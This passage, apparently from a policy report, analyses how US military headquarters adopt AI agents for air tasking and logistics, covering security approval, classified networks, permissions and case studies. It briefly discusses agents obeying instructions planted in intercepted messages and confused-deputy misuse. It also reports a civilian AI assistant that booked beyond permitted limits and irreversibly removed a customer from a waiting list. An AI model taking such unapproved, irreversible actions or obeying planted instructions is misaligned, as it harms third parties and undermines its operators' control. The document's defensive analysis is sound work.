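Software also cannot give consent on behalf of allies. A government that contributes aircraft usually keeps a representative at the centre who can refuse a mission on its behalf. A fixed limit, such as a ban on using its fighters against bridges, is easy to add to an optimisation program. But consent to a particular target may depend on a phone call to the capital, and a minister may withdraw it if a hospital turns out to be nearby. Software can send the request, record the reply and prepare an alternative in case of refusal, but the centre could still have to wait for the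 government's answer even if planning is faster.

Some governments might approve whole classes of missions in advance. They would probably approve refuelling and surveillance this way long before they approved strikes, because putting a tanker in the wrong place is easier to explain to a parliament than bombing a hospital. Automation of the order is therefore likely to start with support flights.

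Mistakes are easiest to miss during assessment. Software that compares images can report that a bomb destroyed a launcher when it hit a decoy. If the centre accepts the report, the next order will leave the real launcher alone and the convoys will sail within its range. Analysts therefore usually want a second source, such as an intercepted message or a later photograph, but it may arrive after planners have started on the next order.

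### Writing the text, deciding the content and sending the order

Once the plan is in a database, writing the order mainly means putting its entries into a fixed format. A conventional program does this better than a language model because it copies a time or a radio frequency exactly. In a daily order of 1,000 missions with 20 entries each, a language model that copied 99.99 percent of the entries correctly would still get about two wrong each day, and either error could send an aircraft to the wrong place. Language models are more useful for writing the instructions that accompany the order, such as procedures for a pilot who loses radio contact, and could also check those instructions for contradictions.

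Even using language models to summarise documents requires rules. According to DOT&E, the commands that defend North America tested procedures for staff who do this, to save time without losing accuracy. Summarising is much easier than writing the instructions in an order, where an omitted condition could endanger a crew.

Sending the order is also technically simple, since messages already travel to units over military networks. The difficulty is giving software the authority to release it. A bad draft wastes some staff time, but once the centre releases an order, ground crews start loading weapons and tankers take off. Correcting it then means reaching every affected unit, some of which may already be in the air.

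Fully automatic production would therefore need much more than a good planning model:

- objectives and target values in a form that software can use
- current data on aircraft, crews, weapons and tankers from every force that takes part
- advance approval of targets and advance allied consent, within clear limits
- permission to change the system of record and release the order
- a reliable way to recall or correct an order that units have already received
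- an operational test at wartime scale, including missing data and broken connections

The Air Force has made the most progress on the data, but it still relies on a mixture of old and new systems. Commanders and governments have to grant the approvals and permissions, however good the models become. Software is therefore not close to writing and issuing the whole order, although the matching stage could become largely automatic within a few years if the planned tools work.

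Smaller changes to an existing order are a more realistic goal. If a tanker breaks down on Thursday morning, software could find the 12 missions that depend on it, move nine to other tankers, delay two and propose cancelling one. A duty officer could approve the whole revision, and the software could then update the order and notify the squadrons. On the scale of delegation, this would be action after approval. It would save the most time when the staff is busiest, but the officer would have much less time to notice, for example, that the cancelled mission was a convoy's only escort.

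## How do security approval, classification and separate databases hold agents back?

An agent that repairs an air tasking order after a tanker breaks down has to run on a classified network, read maintenance and fuel data that other organisations own, and write to the official schedule. Each of these needs permission, usually from a different person, and getting all the permissions can take longer than building the agent.

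### Who grants authority to operate, and on what evidence?

A senior official, called an authorising official, signs each authority to operate and accepts the security risk on the government's behalf. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026) traces this power to a federal law that makes the head of each agency and its chief information officer responsible for protecting data. The Pentagon's chief information officer delegates the power to the services and combatant commands, which appoint officials for particular missions or technologies. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen.

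Security approval covers the software together with its users and their mission, so the same planning tool may need a second approval when another headquarters adopts it. If the tool handles raw intelligence, it usually also needs approval from the intelligence community, over which the Pentagon's chief information officer has no authority. Agents that combine intelligence with operational data will often need this additional approval.

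To get approval, the team behind the software first rates how sensitive its data are. It then selects security controls from a federal catalogue of more than 1,000. A control might be encryption, a limit on who can open an account, or a procedure for closing the account when an officer leaves. Most military systems need several hundred controls. The team puts them in place and collects evidence, such as scan results and written policies. An assessor checks the evidence, and the package goes to the authorising official, who can grant approval for up to three years.

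### Why it takes so long

Nobody has good figures for how long security approval takes. Aquia's *An Overview of the Department of War's New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*, a blog post from a technology company, gives a range of 4 to 18 months, which it calls an average. Carroll looked for official data and found none. She cites a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, in which the process took up to 36 months. So 18 months is plausible for a slow case, but it isn't an upper limit.

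Much of the delay comes before anyone examines the software. No central directory lists the authorising officials, so a newcomer has to find the right official through personal contacts and then ask for access to the website that holds the required forms. In the firm's survey, more than half of the projects lost time waiting for logins or website access. Officials also rarely publish which controls they want. Some insist on every applicable control at once, while others accept a small set of critical ones.

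Systems also have to queue for security approval, because one official may be responsible for hundreds of them with only a handful of staff. If 300 systems had one-year approvals, that official would have to decide more than one case every working day. Approvals also don't transfer automatically between services, so an agent for a joint headquarters might need several. Three nine-month approvals, done one after another, would take 27 months.

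Officials who approve software have little reason to hurry, because they may be blamed for a breach, but Carroll found no mechanism that holds them accountable for the consequences of a delay. One former intelligence officer told an interviewer that software was "the reason that a bunch of civilians had died", because fixes for known faults were waiting for approval. This is one person's belief about an incident that Carroll doesn't identify, but it shows how delay can also be a safety problem.

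Security approval favors established suppliers because software built on a platform the government has already approved, such as Palantir's Foundry, can inherit more than 80 percent of its security controls. An average agent on Foundry could easily reach officers a year before a better one from a company that has to seek approval from scratch.

### Continuous authorisation and the reforms of 2025 and 2026

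Under continuous authorisation, the official approves the process that produces each version of the software. A programmer submits a change, automated tools scan and test it, and if it passes, users get it without a new signature. The official can follow the results as they come in. Kessel Run, the Air Force unit behind KRADOS, adopted this approach in 2018, and in 2024 the Pentagon published criteria for the whole department. In April 2026 the Army was testing its own version, which was almost ready for use, according to Federal News Network's *DoD Modernization Exchange 2026* (2026).

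Continuous authorisation speeds up updates but doesn't make the first approval any easier. It also removes only one source of delay. Kessel Run, for example, had this authorisation for about four years before the Qatar centre produced an air tasking order without the old software.

Several newer reforms are meant to shorten the rest of the process. In April 2025 the Pentagon announced a fast track that would use AI tools to help approve software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Authority To Operate*. That September it introduced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which is supposed to replace periodic paperwork with automation and constant monitoring. Its five phases are design, build, test, onboard and operate. The office of the department's chief information officer (DoW CIO) called the construct "a cultural shift" in its announcement, and the culture may be the hardest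 part to change. A Navy official said that people still think in terms of a three-year approval, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense*.

In 2026 Aaron Bishop, a Pentagon cybersecurity official, still described the security approval process as "1990s mentality" and promised changes "over the coming months", GovCon Wire reports. Carroll thinks the new construct will help most with cloud software that fits existing government platforms, and less with new commercial products or equipment in the field.

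Section 1521 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires deadlines for security approvals, a fast appeal when one stalls, written reasons for delays and regular reports to Congress. This is probably the most important of the reforms, because it gives the officials who cause delays a reason to avoid them. But it doesn't bind the intelligence community's officials, so an agent that reads raw intelligence could get military approval on time and still have to wait for theirs.

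### What does an approval mean if the agent changes?

Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, compared a security approval to "a snapshot in time", because software changes with every patch. An agent can change even more, without anyone editing its code. A headquarters that replaced its language model every three months would use 12 models during a three-year approval, and the 2026 strategy's 30-day rule pushes commands to update at least that often.

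Teams are supposed to document significant changes and sometimes resubmit the package. But the rules don't define "significant" precisely, so a program manager has to choose between sending out the update on a generous reading of the rules and holding it for months. For an agent, a sensible rule would depend on which part changes:

| Part that changes | Example | What the official should ask for |
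|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier replaces the language model | The same behaviour tests, run on the new model |
| Prompt | Staff tell the agent to stop confirming small changes | Proof that no required approval step has disappeared |
| Data source | The agent starts reading intercepted messages | Tests with false instructions hidden in the messages |
| Tools | The agent gains permission to edit the tanker schedule | A new review, since it can now do damage that it couldn't do before |

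Automated scanning won't be enough for the first three. A scanner finds known flaws in code, but it can't detect that a new model obeys planted instructions more readily, because no line of code is faulty. The team has to test behaviour, which takes many trials. If an agent makes no serious mistake in 300 realistic tests, its true error rate could still be as high as 1 percent (at the 95 percent confidence level). At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would make about ten serious mistakes daily.

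Security assessors may not be ready to evaluate AI agents. Carroll describes some who ask cloud services for documents about physical hardware, and she expects AI to widen the gap between what assessors know and the technology they review. She proposes using AI agents as a permanent "red team" that attacks each system to find its weaknesses. This would test the current version of an agent, while the paperwork may describe one from a year ago. She concedes that officials might trust the red team's findings too readily.

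The number of software changes is also likely to grow. New Pentagon procedures for AI-assisted programming took effect on 8 September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). If programmers write updates faster, people or automated tools will have to check them faster.

### Separate networks

An agent with authority to operate can still access only the data on its own network. US forces keep unclassified, secret and top-secret information on separate networks, so a stolen password or a virus on one doesn't expose the others. Cloud services have matching "impact levels". Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified data, with stricter rules at level 5 for systems that matter to national security. Level 6 covers secret data, and level 7 usually means anything classified above secret.

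A supplier has to install and secure a separate copy of its model at each security level. The agreements the Pentagon signed with eight companies in May 2026 cover levels 6 and 7 (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). This is hardest on the most secret networks. US Cyber Command has set up a task force to work out how commercial models can run there safely, according to a Politico story cited in The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. The story links the task force to new models that find security holes faster than the best human hackers. Such a model could help defend a secret network, but could also do a lot of harm there if misused.

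The Marine Corps' new Maven licence lets Marines use the system on more networks, but it doesn't move data between them. Terrill reports that when the service began rolling out Maven in August 2025, dozens of units could use it only through SIPRNet, the military's secret network. If a supply clerk updates the location of 40 trucks on the unclassified network, a planner on SIPRNet will see the change only if someone has also set up a transfer.

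Data transfers between networks usually go through a guard, which is a device or program that checks each file against a set of rules. Moving data up from an unclassified network to a secret one is easier, since the main danger is malicious software. Moving data down is harder because the guard has to keep secret information from going with it. A guard can check a table of coordinates field by field, but a plan that an agent writes in ordinary prose may reveal a secret in a single phrase, so a person will often have to read it before it is transferred. If an agent produced 300 plans, that person would quickly be overwhelmed.

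DASH avoided the whole problem by using unclassified approximations of real weapons data. A working headquarters can't do that.

### Sharing with allies

In coalition operations, access to a secret document can also depend on the reader's nationality. Suppose an agent plans a convoy using British port data, Japanese ship schedules and a US intelligence report that only Americans may see. The plan takes on the strictest marking of its sources, so the British and Japanese officers who have to carry it out can't read it.

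The agent could write a second version without the American report, if it keeps a record of which source each sentence came from. Even then, the plan can reveal what the report said. If the route bends 80 km to the south for no stated reason, a competent navigator will guess that there is a submarine to the north. An American officer with the authority to release information should decide whether to show that bend, because it is a judgement about trust between governments.

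### When the answer is more secret than its sources

Even on a single network, an agent can also reveal a secret by combining unclassified records. Suppose an officer asks an unclassified agent why a hotel near an air base is full. The agent finds that a fighter squadron has cancelled all leave, a port has ordered three times its normal fuel and a field hospital has requested blood by the 14th. It answers that an operation will probably start around the 15th. That date may be the most closely guarded fact in the headquarters, and it is now in a chat log on an unclassified network.

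Under US classification rules, a collection of unclassified items can itself be classified if the combination reveals something new. An agent can combine such items in seconds while answering a harmless question, and it may not flag the answer as sensitive. A human analyst would need days to put the same facts together and would probably recognise that the result was sensitive.

Carroll sees the same danger in her own proposal for agents that collect security assessments from across the government so that officials can reuse them. Each assessment describes the weak points of one system, and an enemy who had all of them would know where to attack first. She therefore wants to try the agents only on low-impact, unclassified systems, and to exclude nuclear command and control permanently.

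A headquarters has a few partial defences. It can run the agent at the classification level of the most sensitive thing the agent might infer, which keeps many users out. It can stop any one agent from reading all the sources, which makes each agent less useful. Or it can have a second program inspect each answer, but that program would need to know which dates and places are secret, so it would become a target itself.

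Better document marking would help with another part of the problem. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of AI tools that classify and declassify documents, with a first version due within 180 days. In his memo, he blamed old procedures for "trapping vital data in stovepipes", according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, and said they were "endangering" the department's mission, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*. An Air Force notice from August reported frequent overclassification and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. A 1 percent error rate on that backlog would mean 1.4 million wrongly marked pages. Marking a page too high keeps useful data from an agent, and marking it too low can expose a source. A tool that reads one document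 at a time would also miss sensitive information that is revealed only when several documents are combined.

### Data that exist but don't arrive

Even on one network, incompatible formats can keep an agent from getting the data it needs. One database lists a ship by name, another by hull number and a third by the name of its task group, and the agent has to match all three to the same ship. If 20 systems each exchange data directly with all the others, programmers have to maintain 190 connections, compared with 20 if the systems use one common format.

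Data can also be out of date even when every database works as designed, for example if the planning database copies the maintenance records only at midnight. An agent could query the maintenance system directly, if the system's owner allows it. Outdated data can have serious consequences, as with the intelligence note that never reached the targeting database during the war with Iran.

Owners also withhold data, sometimes for good reasons. An intelligence agency may worry that wide access will expose a source. Others may not want another command to see how few of their trucks run. The Department of War (2026) tried to overrule data owners in its January strategy. It gave the services and other components 30 days to deliver catalogues listing their data, system interfaces and how to get access, at every classification level. The chief digital and AI office can direct the release of any data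 to a cleared user with a valid purpose, "consistent with security guidelines".

The order to keep such catalogues dates from May 2021, and the Pentagon was still trying to enforce it almost five years later. The new version is stronger because of its seven-day deadline for justifying a refusal. But a catalogue only helps an agent find the fuel figures, and somebody still has to translate, update and correct them.

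A companion memo orders the Pentagon to build a War Data Platform, which is meant to give agents standard, secure access to data across the department, according to Holland & Knight. The platform grows out of Advana, an existing analytics system. The AI strategy also requires suppliers to document their interfaces well enough for other companies to connect without the main contractor's help. If these orders work, a new planning agent could connect once to a shared platform, without dozens of separate negotiations over access. The platform would also be a very attractive target for intruders because it would hold so much data in one place.

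### Limiting what an agent may do

An agent's permissions matter more when it can reach more data. The best public advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand helped write. Its central rule is least privilege, or giving an agent only the access its task requires.

An agent that finds a replacement for a broken tanker needs to read maintenance records and the tanker schedule, and to write a proposed change to a separate draft table. It doesn't need access to email or the target list. If the agent has only the access it needs, an enemy who hides an instruction in a maintenance note can at worst make it propose a bad tanker change. If it could edit the whole air tasking order, the same instruction could make it cancel a convoy's escort.

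The guidance adds several rules that fit a headquarters well:

- Each agent has its own identity and cryptographic keys, so that logs show which one acted.
- A central service checks permission at every request. An agent that relies on a check from start-up could keep using access it should have lost.
- Temporary credentials cover high-impact actions.
- Agents can't change their own permissions or write to the logs that record their actions.
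- The designers or operators decide which actions need human approval, and the agent has no say in it.

The rules have to cover the user as well as the agent, as one of the guidance's invented cases shows. An agent that installs security patches has permission to edit files across a company's computers. An ordinary employee asks it to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, which the employee could not have done directly. Security specialists call this a confused deputy. A clerk in a headquarters could similarly get secret locations by asking an agent with wider access to summarise them. A good defence is to let the agent use only the permissions that both it and the person asking hold.

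A civilian case from August 2026 shows the same weakness in practice. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), an AI assistant asked to book gym classes in Australia changed the booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. The user had not approved either step, and the system evidently let the assistant do more than a customer should be able to do. In July, before the case became public, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) had already urged organisations to monitor agents live and to have a way of stopping them.

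The guidance tells organisations to make agents halt and ask a person when they are unsure. That is a safe default for a payments system, but it is harder to apply in war. If an agent halts at 02:00 while arranging a replacement for a refuelling tanker, the fighters over a convoy may run short of fuel before anyone answers. A headquarters has to decide in advance what happens when an agent halts, for example that the last approved plan stands and a named duty officer gets an alarm.

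The guidance also says organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The US National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, co-wrote the guidance in May 2026. A month later the Pentagon launched Agent Network to give commanders targeting options. Target selection is hard to call low-risk, although a person still chooses the targets and the guidance isn't binding on combatant commands.

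### Which controls are worth the delay?

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called obstacles to data sharing, approval and testing "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. His strategy memo, which also created the board that can waive some of these obstacles, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo offers no evidence for this, and the balance of risks surely differs between a tool that summarises maintenance manuals and one that edits strike missions.

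*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary, argues that the strategy turns oversight from a baseline into an exception that officials can negotiate away. The objection has some force, because a team under pressure to deploy will ask for waivers where its software is weakest. But the objection can make the existing approval process sound safer than it is. Carroll calls much of that process "compliance theater", in which assessors complete checklists without understanding the risks. An Amazon Web Services employee told her that slow approvals sometimes keep more secure designs off classified networks.

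She nevertheless rejects a proposal from the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, to skip the checks before approval altogether and fine suppliers for failures afterwards. A fine can't make leaked data secret again, or undo the harm if an agent corrupts a schedule that aircraft are already flying.

The controls also differ greatly in how long they take. Checking an agent's permission at each request takes a fraction of a second, and separating it from other systems is mostly a one-off job. Both limit the damage an agent can do, whichever model it runs on. Searching for the right official, retyping forms and repeating another service's assessment take months and stop very few intruders. Waiving those steps is probably worthwhile, but a waiver that lets an untested agent write to several systems of record would save a few weeks and could let one bad entry reach all of them.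 To tell which kind of waiver the Pentagon is granting, Congress would need a list of the waivers, the systems they cover and any security incidents that followed.

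## Where have agents moved from drafting to carrying out tasks?

Most of the agents that US headquarters described publicly in 2025 and 2026 draft text or recommend options. A few send intelligence to aircrews or search a network for intruders without an officer approving each step. Nearly all the evidence comes from the commands and task forces that built or use the tools, and no outside body appears to have published a check of their results.

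### Transportation Command in the Iran war

US Transportation Command, or Transcom, moves troops and cargo around the world for the other commands and evacuates the wounded. When the war with Iran began in February 2026, the command moved data scientists and engineers from a separate building onto the floor of its operations centre. In *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026), Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, said that these specialists built about 33 apps in the first two weeks. Staff brought them a problem, and they had 24 hours to produce a basic working version, which they improved as people used it. Some were dashboards, so not all 33 were agents.

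One tool read the hundreds of pages of State Department cables coming in for the command's political adviser and summarised those likely to affect transport, such as cables about restrictions on bases or airspace. Another tool went through 24 hours of data on aircraft and cargo. Each morning Gen. Randall Reed, who leads Transcom, could ask what had happened and get a summary in about 15 seconds, including the number of movements and how many were late.

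Samuelson said this summary used to take four or five people hours. If each of them spent three hours on it, the tool saved 12 to 15 hours of work a day. That is plausible, because much of the job is counting records that are already in Maven. But people also learn things while they compile a report. An officer who reviews each late flight may notice that four were waiting for the same spare part, which a count would leave out.

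The Vanguard USA's summary of the same interview describes tools that used data on munitions consumption to anticipate demand. Others filled gaps in fuel data and in maintenance records for aircraft and boats. Fetching a missing figure from another database is fairly safe, but if the software estimates the figure, an officer may mistake the estimate for a report from the base.

The airfield tool fits the definition of an agent best. Spain blocked access early in the war, and Transcom used agents to assess airfields, according to a July 2026 Air & Space Forces Magazine report cited by The Vanguard USA. An agent with this job might check runway lengths, parking, fuel and overflight permission for 50 airfields, then look for a tanker that would make a distant one usable. A person still has to choose the airfield, and a host government has to agree. In DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled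 logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026), Reed discussed rerouting aircraft through other airfields and ports. He credited "'smart' systems of various kinds" with speeding up options and decisions, but that doesn't show that an agent's assessment changed where any aircraft landed.

About half of the 33 tools are still in use, which is a respectable share for prototypes built in a day, and some of the others may have answered questions that mattered only in the first weeks. The Vanguard USA found no independent confirmation of the number of apps, and no sign that anyone had verified the time savings. Transcom also achieved large time savings before today's agents existed. According to Air University's *Application of AI for Global Transportation Planning*, an earlier program, DART, cut deployment planning from four days to hours. A fair test of the new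 tools would therefore compare them with good conventional software as well as with people.

### Reports and orders

In November 2026 Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads a Pentagon task force on generative AI, gave two more examples. An agent that his team built at Fort Campbell, alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. Another, for the White House's World Cup task force, cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, MeriTalk reports. Hetrick's task force has a reason to publicise its best results, because it exists to speed up the adoption of AI (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*).

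Hetrick's figures also don't show whether the agent drafts work for soldiers or carries out tasks itself. Soldiers could be spending the remaining 15 hours checking the agent's work, or the agent could be spending them changing network settings by itself.

Col. Ryan Bell, who commanded a brigade from the same division in a training battle, was more critical. He found language models helpful for mission analysis and for producing orders. His brigade had its orders ready about 72 hours ahead, which gave the battalions time to rehearse and build obstacles. But Siegel's *The Army Builds an AI-Enabled “Drone Contact” Layer for Combat* quotes him as saying the models were "not good for developing courses of action", which he thought needed a skilled staff. A brigade fights at the tactical level, but his assessment is useful because he had to fight using the resulting plan.

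It is harder to tell whether the Marine Corps' new situation reports involve an agent. Terrill reports that the service replaced its manual process with a Maven application, but that could be just an on-screen form that sends a unit's position and strength to a shared map. Even a form would help later agents by making data easier to access. A 2026 CSET study of ammunition resupply and the air tasking cycle found that the main obstacle to such software is access to data, much of which exists only at individual units in slides and spreadsheets.

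### Intelligence sent to the cockpit

The clearest public example of action without step-by-step approval comes from Air Force Special Operations Command. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, told a Senate committee in May 2026 that a small team had started using AI "bots" on the first day of the war to warn aircraft of Iranian threats. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that the bots convert Top Secret intelligence to the Secret level and make it available in cockpits within two or three seconds, a process that used to take people 20 to 30 minutes. Conley said the team had put humans "on the loop, instead of in the process the whole time".

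A person usually has to read a text before it moves to a lower classification, but threat warnings may be easier to automate. Software could send only the type and coordinates of a missile battery, leaving out everything about how the intelligence services found it. A mistake would still be serious, since a wrong position could lead a crew towards the battery, and nobody can take back a secret once a crew has read it. But waiting is also dangerous, because an aircraft flying at 300 km/h covers 100 to 150 km during a wait of 20 to 30 minutes.

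Conley said he had data indicating that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in 60 days. He gave no number, and it would be hard to establish one, because a crew that turns away from a missile battery might never have come within its range, and the battery might not have fired. The two or three seconds are much easier to measure. The bots may follow a fixed sequence of steps, which would make them ordinary automation with an AI component rather than agents.

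### Army Cyber Command's step-by-step approach

Army Cyber Command has given the fullest account of how a headquarters decides what agents may do alone. FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025) reports that in 2025 the command was introducing GHOSTCREW, a tool that predicted routes of attack and recommended responses, while people made the final decision. In April 2026 the command set up Task Force Lexington to build agents for specific cyber jobs. SC Media's *Army establishes new task force to explore AI in cyber command* reports that seventeen groups of these agents now scan the military network every day, and that none may accept a risk by itself.

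At US Army Cyber Command, people watch each agent perform routine tasks, and a governance board then decides whether it may do a task unsupervised (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). The commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, claimed in the same article that an agent did in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. Eubank didn't describe the work or how good the result was.

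He also said that a human is in the loop for all of the agents' work, but that depends on what counts as work. Human teams check the agents daily and retrain them where necessary, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*. If an agent scans the network for hours between checks, people are on the loop for the scanning and in the loop only for actions that require their consent first. Retraining also complicates the board's job, because a retrained agent may no longer merit the permission it earned.

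The next step is to let agents respond to attacks. The Army has started Project Griffin, whose agents would act on a threat without someone having to get to a keyboard immediately. In The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*, Eubank calls it an open question whether people are "ready to let the agent actually take action". The Army's existing monitoring platform detects malicious activity about 90 percent of the time, but this figure doesn't include false alarms.

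False alarms matter much more when software can act on them. Suppose an agent examines a million connections a day, of which 100 are hostile. It flags 90 of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest, or about 1,000. If it blocks everything it flags, it cuts off about 11 harmless connections for every hostile one. Most of these errors would be only a nuisance, but one might cut a headquarters off from its fuel database.

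### Has an agent issued an order by itself?

No public evidence shows an AI agent issuing an operational order by itself. The documented cases compare as follows:

| Case | What the software does | What people still do | Level of delegation | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcom summaries | Selects and condenses information | Read it and decide what to do | Drafts | The command's AI chief |
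| Transcom airfields | Assesses alternatives | Choose one and get permission | Recommends | The command's AI chief |
| 101st Airborne cyber agent | Speeds up an unspecified workflow | Unclear | Unclear | The task force that built it |
| Marine Corps situation reports | Handles reports in Maven | Probably supply the facts | Unclear, possibly no agent | The service |
| Special operations warnings | Converts intelligence and sends it to aircraft | Watch the process | Acts under supervision | The command's general |
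| Army Cyber Command agents | Scan the network and analyse the results | Check daily and decide which risks to accept | Acts under supervision when scanning | The command's general |

Senior officers say that humans will keep the most serious decisions. CSET quotes Adm. Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Iran war, as saying in March 2026 that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026) reports a similar promise about nuclear weapons from Adm. Richard Correll of US Strategic Command. A log of actual approvals could show whether practice matches these statements of policy.

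The closest thing to an agent that issues orders is a tactical system called Strike-AI. Bell said it was designed to get from detection to attack in under a minute by automatically routing information to request artillery fire or launch attack drones, according to Siegel. Someone can refuse a request for artillery fire, so it isn't an order, but it is less clear who approves the drone launches. Secret systems might also go further than public ones, and Samuelson said many details of Transcom's tools are classified. But commands have been eager to publicise what their agents can do, so their silence about agents that issue orders is some evidence that none exist.

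None of the cases in the table clearly belongs at the level where software acts after approval, though we might expect headquarters to try that before letting software act unsupervised. This is probably because changing a plan requires permission to write to a system of record. The special operations tool delivers information without changing any plan, and scanning a network mostly involves reading data.

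The technical connections may already be improving. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told Congress that the Pentagon had set up two-way data sharing with GATES and TRAC2ES, which track air cargo and medical evacuations. This could let an approved change go straight into the official record, though he didn't claim that agents make such changes. He also reported more than 60,000 agents on GenAI.mil, but his examples were drafting agents that look up law and answer questions.

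### Scale AI's proposal

In January 2026 Scale AI published a plan for agents that would do much more than draft. If a cheap sensor picked up something odd, an agent would immediately send a better sensor to look. Other agents would keep a campaign plan up to date as the battle changed. Tadross and Jonker, who present the plan for the company, want commanders to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they set the intent and direct the software's logic.

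This is a proposal from a supplier, Scale AI, for systems it was still developing. No public evidence shows that any headquarters has let the company's agents redirect sensors or rewrite a plan without approval. The Pentagon's European Command was also developing an "Agentic Warfighting" initiative in May 2026, according to Stanley. Agent Network, one of the projects in the Pentagon's January strategy, presents options to commanders.

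Officers in a military headquarters approve plans, targets and orders, and most data never reach the commander. Tadross and Jonker are right that a commander who manually reviews every data packet creates a "fatal bottleneck", but no headquarters works that way. A headquarters could automate nearly all its data handling without removing any of the officers' approval steps.

Redirecting a sensor can do harm even if it can turn back. A drone that leaves a strait to inspect a fishing boat may miss a submarine that passes in the meantime, and an enemy who learned the rule for redirecting drones could lure them away with cheap decoys. A sensible limit would let agents redirect only spare sensors and leave the ones that protect a convoy to an officer.

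When plans update themselves, small changes add up. Suppose a commander lets an agent move a convoy's departure by up to 30 minutes. If the agent makes ten 30-minute delays in a day, each for a good reason, the convoy leaves five hours late, after its air cover has left, even though the agent never broke the rule. The headquarters should therefore measure the limit from the plan the commander last approved, so that the agent has to ask before the total exceeds 30 minutes.

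### Which tasks are likely to come first?

The best tasks to delegate first are frequent, reversible and easy to check, and do little harm when they go wrong. Suppose an airlift headquarters makes 200 small schedule changes a day and an officer spends two minutes approving each, or nearly seven hours in total. If software made the changes alone and got 1 percent wrong, staff would have two mistakes a day to fix, which would take half an hour at 15 minutes each. Delegation is clearly worthwhile as long as a mistake does no harm beyond the time spent fixing it. But if one of the month's 60 mistakes could leave a convoy without air cover, an officer should keep approving the flights that protect convoys.

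Frequent tasks also produce evidence about the software's reliability quickly. At 200 changes a day, 15 days without a serious mistake would suggest a true rate of such mistakes below 0.1 percent. A headquarters that opens a new supply route twice a year would never build up such a record. The record only helps if someone can tell when the software was wrong. This is easy with a count of late flights, which anyone can compare with the database, but officers may still disagree about whether a campaign plan was sound after the war is over.

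Changes made by software can often be reversed only for a limited time. If the software sends a tanker aircraft to a different patrol area, the aircraft can turn around ten minutes after take-off, but three hours later it may not have the fuel to reach its original area. An officer who reviews the changes every evening could find the mistake too late to correct it, so the time between checks has to be shorter than the time in which a mistake can be undone.

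By these standards, an agent could soon add a replacement pilot to a mission's chat group, or ask a base for a missing fuel figure, without anyone's approval. Routine ammunition deliveries, one of the tasks CSET examined, are harder to hand over. A misdirected truck can turn back, but the unit that should have received the shells may already have run out. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is exploring AI that would draft and conclude contracts, with people still involved. Standard clauses are easy to check, but a signature commits money, so it makes sense for a person to sign.

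The special operations tool fails two of these tests, since its messages can't be recalled and a bad one could get a crew killed. The command used it anyway because a warning that arrives half an hour late may be worthless. The tests should therefore also include the harm a delay could do. In a war, that harm may lead headquarters to delegate dangerous tasks before they have finished delegating routine ones.

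### When a summary shapes the decision

A drafting tool can also influence decisions that nobody has formally delegated to it. Transcom's cable tool chose which messages the political adviser was likely to read. If it had left out a cable about a dispute inside a host government because the text never mentioned airfields, the adviser would still have made every decision, but without that information. The command might then have learned of the problem only when it lost access to a base.

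Staff can guard against this by reading some of what the software leaves out. Suppose 2 percent of the omitted cables are important and an officer reads ten at random each day. The officer has about an 18 percent chance of finding at least one important cable on a given day, and about a 76 percent chance over a week. This check takes little time and can reveal that a tool keeps missing the same kind of message, but it is too slow to catch one urgent cable.

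In *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026), an Army captain says that Army Cyber Command's NimbusAI moves soldiers from digging through data to assessing "an already-identified threat". That saves them a great deal of work, but they never see a threat that the software misses.

Even a correct count of late flights depends on how "late" is defined. If Reed's morning summary counted a flight as late only after two hours, it would omit 30 flights that each arrived 110 minutes behind schedule. According to The Vanguard USA, Transcom's data also feed the dashboard of the commander in the Middle East through shared links, which replaced slides and emails from staff. The links keep the figures current, but because nobody has to write a slide, there is one fewer person who might add a note about such delays.

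## Do officers check machine recommendations or pass them through?

With most headquarters agents, an officer still has to read, choose or approve something before a plan changes. That step protects the headquarters only if the officer notices bad recommendations. There is little evidence on whether officers do, and it is mixed. Air defence crews have trusted a machine too much and killed allied airmen, but in the largest experiment with military personnel, participants trusted software less than human analysts.

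### Justified trust and automation bias

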